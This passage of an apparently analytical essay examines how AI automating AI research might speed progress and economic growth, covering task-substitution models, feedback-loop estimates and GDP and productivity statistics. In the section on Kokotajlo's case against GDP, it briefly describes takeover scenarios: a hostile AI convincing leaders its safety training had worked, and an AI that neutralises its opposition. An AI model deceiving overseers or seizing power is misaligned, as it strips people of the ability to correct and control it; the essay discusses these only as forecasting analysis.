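| Share of researchers' tasks that AI takes over | Speed-up, σ near 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
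|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 times | 1.8 times | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 2 times | 2.7 times | 4 times |
| 50% | 3 times | 4.8 times | 9 times |
| 90% | 15 times | 48 times | 225 times |

The speed of research depends more on how many tasks AI takes over than on how well it does them. In the first row, machines become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, yet research only a little more than doubles in speed. A tenfold speed-up, Jones's threshold for transformative AI, requires AI to take over about half of the researchers' tasks, however capable it is. If AI takes over 60 percent of them, machines must also become about 100 times as productive as they are now, and at 80 percent about 10 times.

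The table overstates AI's effect in one respect, because its figures are calculated as if microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings also improve without limit. If half of the spending on equipment and materials goes to things that AI can't improve, the 225 in the last row falls to about 18.

Jones takes his σ from an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields, where the median estimate was about 0.5. That study compared teams that differed in their people, not in their machines. He also equates this value with Amdahl's law, but the two match only loosely. If a tenth of the work stays as slow as before, Amdahl's law allows a tenfold speed-up, while his formula allows a hundredfold speed-up. Amdahl's calculation already includes the time that shifts to the slow part, and Jones's movable budget counts such a shift again.

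AI laboratories divide their money differently from the laboratory in his example. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models, and that OpenAI used 90 percent of its 2024 research computing for experiments rather than final training runs. Suppose a laboratory that spends a third of its budget on people and the rest on experiments gets unlimited machine researchers for free. With σ at 0.5, its research would go 2.25 times as fast if it could spend the old salaries on more chips, and 1.5 times as fast if there were no more chips to buy. With σ at 0.8 and chips for sale, it would go at most 7.6 times as fast. Attempts to measure how well labour replaces experiments in AI research have been inconclusive.

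Better algorithms might loosen this limit by reducing the computation each experiment needs, depending on how large experiments have to be. If a trial on a tiny model reliably shows what will work on a huge one, machine researchers can run more trials on the same chips as algorithms improve. But if every trial needs a hundredth of the computation of the final training run, the laboratory can run only a hundred trials with the computation of one final run, no matter how good its algorithms become. Chan and colleagues report that the limited data rule out an explosion driven by software alone if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, and that nobody knows whether they do.

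Training time is a separate constraint. A large training run can take three months or more, so a laboratory that must finish one model before starting the next can train at most about four a year, even with a million machine researchers. It can get around this limit by repeatedly improving the same model after training, though it is unclear how much improvement this allows.

AI may also improve only some of the algorithms used in training. If training consisted of two processes that each used half of the computation, and AI eliminated nearly all the computation needed for one, the total would fall by almost half. Progress would then stop until somebody improved the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a model run faster, and least where it takes many, as in designing a new architecture.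 A few months of very rapid progress would therefore be weak evidence that an explosion had begun.

### A bet against Amdahl's law

AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI speeding up AI research in stages until people can no longer keep up. One critic called it a bet against Amdahl's law, because the parts of research that AI can't speed up should limit the overall speedup. People who expect very fast AI progress have had to answer objections like this.

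The scenario's defenders replied that their estimates already allowed for bottlenecks. But the critic had understood "superhuman AI researcher" more narrowly than the forecasters did. One defender explained that such a system would probably have to compete with the best human experts at basically everything except vision. If AI does all the tasks quickly, Amdahl's law doesn't limit the overall speedup, because no slow tasks remain. The critic accepted that the objection had rested largely on misunderstanding the term.

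The broad definition answers the objection, and it makes a huge speed-up more plausible once the milestone arrives, but it also makes an early arrival less plausible. The defenders' dates depend on AI becoming good at nearly all non-physical tasks at around the same time. One of them also thought that the crucial skill was research taste, the judgement of which ideas are worth trying, and that it carries over fairly well between fields.

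If they are right, AI research has less of a head start than it seems. A system that can match the best experts at almost anything on a screen could also do the solar firm's permits, contracts and accounts. Other offices would be automated later than the AI laboratories mainly because they would take longer to adopt the system.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The share of code written by AI is the easiest aspect of AI research automation to measure. Anthropic reports that AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of its approved code in January 2025 and over 80 percent in May 2026. Its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

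Neither number measures how fast research goes. If writing code takes half of a researcher's day and AI does 80 percent of it instantly, the day's work gets done 1.7 times as fast. The extra lines may also be worth less than the ones people used to write by hand. A more informative figure from Anthropic is the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, which Chan and colleagues report rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. (Their co-authors include Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, so they are not outsiders assessing the industry.)

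In a METR survey, technical workers estimated their productivity gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times, and survey results in Anthropic's own report on its Claude Mythos Preview model put the gain at roughly 4 times. Cunningham and colleagues find the size of these estimates hard to interpret but the upward trend clear.

Even a true fourfold gain in researchers' productivity would make AI progress less than four times as fast. In the laboratory that spends a third of its budget on people, with σ at 0.5, it speeds up research by 44 percent if the laboratory can buy more chips and by 33 percent if it can't. An eightfold gain raises the speed-up with more chips only to 62 percent, because by then experiments are the main constraint.

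AI progress seems to have accelerated. By METR's measure, the length of tasks that AI can complete doubled about every seven months at first, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. But companies also used far more chips and hired more researchers over the same period, so the acceleration can't be credited to AI's own work alone.

### When the feedback sustains itself

A speed-up feeds on itself if each improvement in AI makes the next one come faster, even with no growth in chips or staff. Cunningham and colleagues express the condition as a product of three numbers:

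(return to research) × (response of research to AI's ability) × (response of AI's ability to better algorithms) > 1

The first number compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. It is about 1, because both rates have been roughly threefold a year. The last number is about 6.5 if ability is measured with Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. The middle number must then be at least 0.15, so an AI that scores one point higher on the index must make research at least 15 percent more productive. The researchers' rough estimate for the period since coding agents arrived is 9 percent.

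The feedback loop therefore has a strength of about 0.6. An extra 1 percent of progress in algorithms leads to a further 0.6 percent, then about 0.35 percent, and so on, for a total of roughly 2.4 percent. Feedback of this strength speeds up progress considerably but dies out by itself.

This conclusion could easily change. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7 percent and mean that the loop already sustains itself. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort has grown faster than threefold as a result, each unit of effort has achieved less and the threshold is higher. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger and don't rule out that it will soon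 sustain itself.

Chan and colleagues examine what happens after AI takes over all AI research. Their parameter r is above 1 if growth in the machine workforce more than offsets the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Central estimates for three areas of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9, but the uncertainty ranges for two of them extend well below 1. With average values, each doubling in the quality of AI software takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then a year's progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. An economy growing at 3 percent a year would expand by about 4 percent over those 17 months. The calculation leaves out limits on computing and data, a big omission given how much AI laboratories spend on experiments.

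*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors in which progress in one speeds up progress in others. Better software helps researchers design better hardware, for example, and higher output funds more research of every kind. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and only 5 percent automation in the other sectors is enough to produce a singularity, where modeled output becomes infinite, within six years.

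Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent an enormous acceleration of research if task automation advances fast enough. In Benjamin Jones's formula, with σ at 0.5, halving the share of the budget that goes to the remaining slow tasks quadruples the maximum speed of research. If AI halves that share every year, the maximum quadruples every year. If the share shrinks by 1.7 percent a year, the pace at which machines took over human tasks in the American economy after 1950, the maximum rises by only about 3.5 percent a year. The two papers therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest, since Jones shows how much a given bottleneck limits research and Davidson and colleagues show what happens as the bottleneck shrinks. For AI research, the tasks to watch are experiments, which need chips however good the machine researchers are.

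Competition may also affect what laboratories do with faster research. In the model in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), AI makes ambitious combinations of distant ideas easier, but it also helps rivals replace each invention sooner. Beyond a certain level of automation, firms may therefore turn to safer, incremental work. Knowledge can still grow faster because inventions arrive more often, but its growth can slow if firms become too cautious.

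### From the laboratory to the economy

The economic loop can start without visible GDP growth. Cunningham and colleagues note that "output" in their model can stand for one company's revenue, which pays for more chips and data. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, and investors fund most of their spending. The loop can run for years on sums that are small compared with world output.

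If AI research is automated first, what happens next depends on how well AI's skill at it carries over to other work. AI agents can test a change to an algorithm and learn from the result within hours. In biology, the feedback may be slower and more expensive. AI could therefore become superhuman at improving algorithms and still need years of data from hospitals or building sites before it could do the work there. Benjamin Jones describes a "double bottleneck", in which slow steps hold back research within each field and the slow fields hold back the whole economy.

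But if the skill does carry over, AI research would automate the last tasks in the rest of the economy, or at least those done on a computer, much faster than past trends suggest. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to match human professionals at all cognitive tasks would far surpass them within a year. Firms elsewhere might have adopted only a little partial automation by then, so there would have been hardly any warning in the growth figures.

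Ege Erdil, co-author of *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, expects full automation to take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026, he gave 2040 as his median date. He saw about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. If his median date is right, other industries will have well over a decade to adopt AI that does only part of their work.

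## What output statistics can show, and what they show so far

If other industries do spend a decade with AI that handles only part of their work, the growth figures should eventually show how much partial automation is worth. But real GDP, the usual measure of output, adds up what an economy produces for sale, adjusted for prices, rather than tracking what machines can do. It therefore responds weakly to progress in anything that is already cheap.

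### When half of the basket gets cheap

Suppose households spend $50 on things AI can make, such as software and legal advice, and $50 on things it can't, such as haircuts and nursing, and always want the two in the same proportions. If AI cuts the price of the first group to a tenth of what it was, the original basket costs $55, so an income of $100 buys 1.82 baskets. If AI cuts that price to a ten-thousandth, the basket costs $50.005 and the same income buys 2.00. The AI in the second case is a thousand times more efficient, but measured output is only 10 percent higher.

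Even this near-doubling requires workers to move from the cheap half of the basket to the other half. It also depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which here is between the two halves rather than between tasks.

| σ between the two halves | Output if one half gets 10 times cheaper | Output if it gets 10,000 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1.82 times | 2.00 times |
| 0.3 | 2.08 times | 2.69 times |
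| 0.5 | 2.31 times | 3.92 times |
| 1 | 3.16 times | 100 times |

If buyers would happily take more software in place of haircuts, GDP would register the difference between the two AIs very clearly. If they wouldn't, it can't. American statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of current spending, and with fixed proportions and a ten-thousandfold fall in price, the cheap half's share is 0.01 percent. Doubling the amount of it would then add about 0.01 percent to GDP. (Computers' falling share of business income is a milder case of the same thing.)

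I'd be wrong to call this an error in the statistics, since households with fixed wants really are only twice as well off.

GDP is not a reliable measure of what AI can do, and it mismeasures output that nobody pays for. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems by October 2026. Statisticians value most research at what it costs to produce, so a proof that had eluded mathematicians for decades may add no more to GDP than the cost of the computing it used.

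### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), published several years before AI 2027, Daniel Kokotajlo objects to using GDP as a metric on broader grounds. He argues that the important date is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He thinks it could easily come years before growth picks up.

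Faster growth and loss of control over AI would both be delayed effects of AI abilities, but perhaps of different abilities and with different delays. Anyone who expects the two to coincide has to explain why the abilities should arrive together and why the delays should match.

Kokotajlo gives several reasons why growth might take longer. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than the people it replaces, and firms have to design products, build factories and compete with established rivals. Gaining political influence requires much less. An AI that costs $1 million a day to run is too expensive to replace accountants, but a political faction might pay for its advice. A hostile AI might only need to convince the people in power that its safety training had worked, without having to win a war. And if superpowers hoard their best systems, those systems may never reach the market.

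He also gives a historical example. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output was still on its old trend, and growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. This is decent evidence that power can shift without growth, but weaker evidence that it can shift without warning, because the conquests took two centuries and were obvious to the conquered.

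Two of his scenarios show how Christiano's output-doubling criterion could mislead. In one, weaker AI has been profitable and alarming for years, but firms deploy it so slowly that world growth goes from 3 percent a year to 300 percent without a period at around 30 percent. This takeoff counts as fast under the criterion, even though everybody saw it coming. In the other, a government requisitions the largest computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon neutralises its opposition but is too expensive to transform the economy, so output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. That meets the criterion for a slow takeoff, but by the time growth took off it was already too late to act.

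Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. By Kokotajlo's account, Christiano replied that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier ones. Firms could then deploy each version and speed up the economy with it in the months or years before a substantially better one exists. This reply disputes the delay that Kokotajlo relies on, though it is more convincing for software than for anything that needs a factory.

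People can also check whether world output has doubled. Kokotajlo would rather define a slow takeoff by whether small failures come before catastrophic ones, whether many developers have comparable systems, and whether people are worried in time. He admits that this definition has no precise criteria, so people could keep disagreeing about what counts as a warning.

The strongest reason to keep watching GDP here is that the timing of economic gains is a question about output. If Kokotajlo is right, ordinary GDP growth is no reassurance about danger from AI. But that would not imply that AI that does nine tenths of the work is worth little, which is the claim the case for back-loaded value depends on.

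### Growth, investment and revenue up to late 2026

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, after 2.2 percent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The average since 1947 is 3.1 percent, but one quarter means little. A month earlier the bureau had estimated third-quarter growth at 3.4 percent, which Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) described as better than the previous three quarters. First-quarter growth was therefore below 3.4 percent, and growth in the last quarter of 2025 was only 0.2 percent (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). Together, these figures put growth over the year to September at about 2.5 percent at most.

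Labour productivity, or output per hour of work, is more informative because it leaves out growth from people working more. It rose 2.1 percent over the same year (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). Since the end of 2019 it has grown 2.2 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019 (Times of Oman, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026). Part of this improvement appeared only when the Bureau lowered its count of hours worked in early 2026. That revision and one more quarter of data raised the post-2019 rate from 2.0 to 2.2 percent.

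Syverson (2026), an economist at the University of Chicago, dates the faster growth from mid-2022, when AI investment was still small and ChatGPT was a few months from release. A livelier job market and a wave of new firms during the pandemic fit that date better than AI does, though he thinks AI may be contributing by now. In March 2026, Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* went further and reported signs of AI in the revised national data, after Imas had found none earlier. Even if AI explains all of the extra 0.7 points of growth a year, GDP per person would be only 7 percent higher after a decade. Productivity grew faster between 1995 and 2004, by nearly 3 percent a year.

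Total factor productivity (TFP), which also takes equipment into account, has grown only modestly. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate the chance that the United States has entered a period of high productivity growth. For the end of 2025, the estimate is 57 percent based on labour productivity but 21 percent based on TFP. The gap suggests workers are producing more mainly because they have more equipment.

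The same model would have given an inconclusive result in 1997, when the boom of the 1990s was already under way. The statistics are therefore slow to distinguish growth of 2 percent from growth of 3 percent. This delay makes the early effects of AI harder to detect, but the 19 percent annual growth that Christiano's criterion requires would be obvious without a model.

Data centres make the growth figures harder to interpret. GDP counts a data centre when firms build it, but investors expect the returns later and may never get them. The economist Jason Furman estimated that data centres and related investment accounted for about 90 percent of American growth in the first half of 2025 (The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*). Econbrowser points out that the net contribution is smaller because much of the equipment is imported. If a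 $10 billion data centre contains $6 billion of imported chips, GDP rises by $4 billion.

AI companies' revenue is better evidence that partial automation already has economic value. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue had reached a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026. Superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) had expected $90 billion by December. AI 2027, which many readers considered extreme, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, whereas Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

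Todd also observes that AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far. This is consistent with AI revenue of $100 billion, which is about 0.1 percent of world output. Revenue is also only a rough guide to added output, because a firm that pays $1 million for AI may save $3 million, or may just have cancelled $1 million of other software.

### From single tasks to whole firms

Studies of single tasks report much larger gains than the national figures show. Syverson cites *Generative AI at Work*, in which Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed about 5,000 customer-support agents. Those with an AI assistant resolved roughly 15 percent more problems an hour.

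The gains shrink when researchers look at whole jobs and firms. In Humlum and Vestergaard's research on Danish workers, chatbot users saved around 3 percent of their working time. *Firm Data on AI*, by Yotzov and colleagues, surveyed almost 6,000 executives in four countries. Most of their firms used AI, but more than 80 percent reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years.

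Much of this drop from 15 percent to almost nothing may be due to arithmetic rather than bottlenecks. If customer support makes up a tenth of a company's labour costs, agents who work 15 percent faster reduce its total labour costs by 1.3 percent even if it has no bottlenecks, and an executive could easily miss a saving that small.

A proper test would compare a firm's total cost saving with the sum of the savings on its tasks, each weighted by its share of costs. Suppose people get 15 percent faster at tasks that make up half of the firm's costs. Without bottlenecks, costs should fall by about 6.5 percent for the same output. If they fall by only 1 percent, most of the saved time is being wasted. Each of the three studies measures either the total saving or the task savings, but none measures both in the same firms.

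Syverson checks whether sectors' contributions to national productivity growth rose more between 2007–19 and 2019–25 where more firms had adopted AI. They did, but the relationship is weak enough to be chance. Much of the weakness comes from retail, which improved a lot with little AI. Without retail the relationship is more than twice as strong, though Syverson warns against dropping a sector because it doesn't fit. More seriously, about half of the later period came before generative AI was in wide use, so gains that finance or information made in 2020 for other reasons strengthen the apparent link with AI.

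### The productivity J-curve

Firms that adopt a new technology often have to retrain staff and redesign how they work before they gain much from it. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson showed that these changes can also distort productivity statistics, in a pattern they call the productivity J-curve.

Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce $10 million of goods a year, and then ten of them spend a year reorganising the firm around AI. Recorded output falls to $9 million while hours stay the same, so measured productivity drops by 10 percent. If the ten had built a new office instead, statisticians would have counted it as investment. A better organisation is also an asset, but it doesn't appear in the accounts.

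The following year, all 100 employees are back at work and produce $11 million, so measured productivity jumps by 22 percent. The statistics now overstate the gain in efficiency, because part of the jump is a return on the reorganisation, which they never recorded.

For earlier technologies, the statistics could understate productivity for well over a decade, eventually by more than 10 percent (Syverson). A gap of 10 percent built up over ten years would lower measured growth by about 1 percentage point a year, more than the whole acceleration since the 2010s. The figures could therefore in principle omit a substantial effect of AI. But almost any disappointing figure would be consistent with an unmeasured boom, so supporting the J-curve explanation requires separate evidence of how much firms are spending on reorganisation.

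### Four explanations for the small effect on output

Economists could explain the gap between AI's abilities and its effect on output in at least four ways. All four are compatible with slow growth now and faster growth later, so national output totals can't distinguish between them. But they imply different outcomes for individual firms and consumers.

| Explanation | Where the gain is | What it predicts that the others don't |
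|---|---|---|
| Task complementarity | Waiting for the tasks people still do | Work piles up before the last human task, and output jumps when a machine takes it over |
| Slow reorganisation | Waiting for training and new ways of working | Firms gain as they reorganise, even if the AI doesn't improve and people keep the same tasks |
| Slow diffusion | With the few who use AI heavily | Heavy users are already far ahead, and total output rises in step with their number |
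| Mismeasurement | Already here, but not in GDP | Physical counts, or surveys of what people would pay, reveal large gains that the accounts omit |

Slow diffusion alone may explain the totals. AI helped with 5.7 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025, according to Todd. If it cut the time for those tasks by a third, it saved about 2 percent of all work. Spread over the three years since ChatGPT's release, that is roughly 0.6 percentage points a year, which would be hard to detect in the productivity figures. Most firms in the executive survey had already adopted AI, which counts against a simple version of this explanation, but they may have used it very little.

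The evidence for complementarity is mostly indirect. Demirer and colleagues found that AI tends to do adjacent tasks, which fits their model of dependent tasks but doesn't measure total output. Labour's share of American output fell to 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947 (Times of Oman). If human work had become the scarce input everywhere, the Baumol effect should have raised that share. The fall is some evidence against economy-wide human bottlenecks, but it isn't decisive, because the share also falls when machines take over more tasks and had been declining long before generative AI.

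Reorganisation and complementarity are hard to tell apart because AI improves while firms reorganise. A firm that adopted AI in 2023 and does well in 2026 has had three years of practice, but it also has much better AI than it started with. Researchers could compare firms that use the same system today but adopted AI at different times. If the early adopters are well ahead with the same human tasks still in place, practice and reorganisation matter. Researchers could also compare firms that adopted AI at the same time but differ in whether a person must approve every result. If the firms that need approval lag far behind, the approval step is probably the bottleneck.

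Mismeasurement is more plausible for consumers, who get a lot of AI free, than for businesses. A law firm that works twice as fast should eventually handle more cases, charge less or employ fewer people, and official statistics cover all three, if imperfectly. The J-curve is a temporary exception, whereas the value of a free chatbot may never appear in GDP.

The revenue counts against the strongest version of back-loaded value, in which AI that does part of a job is almost worthless. Some customers may be experimenting, but experiments alone are unlikely to explain $100 billion a year. The small effect on output supports back-loaded value, but much more weakly, because people who expect visible growth before takeoff should also expect a small effect at this stage.

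If AI companies' revenue kept tripling each year from July 2026, it would reach $300 billion in 2027, $900 billion in 2028, $2.7 trillion in 2029 and $8.1 trillion in 2030. Even if all of that revenue were new output, it would add only about 0.2 percent to world output in the first year and 0.6 percent in the second, which ordinary revisions to output statistics could hide. It would add nearly 2 percent in the third year and about 5 percent in the fourth, which would be hard to miss.

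By around 2030, revenue and growth figures should make it possible to distinguish between these explanations. If AI revenue keeps tripling and world economic growth stays ordinary, AI is probably displacing other spending rather than adding to output, and slow diffusion will no longer be a good explanation for the lack of faster growth. If revenue levels off while AI keeps improving, customers may have run out of jobs where partial automation is worth paying for.
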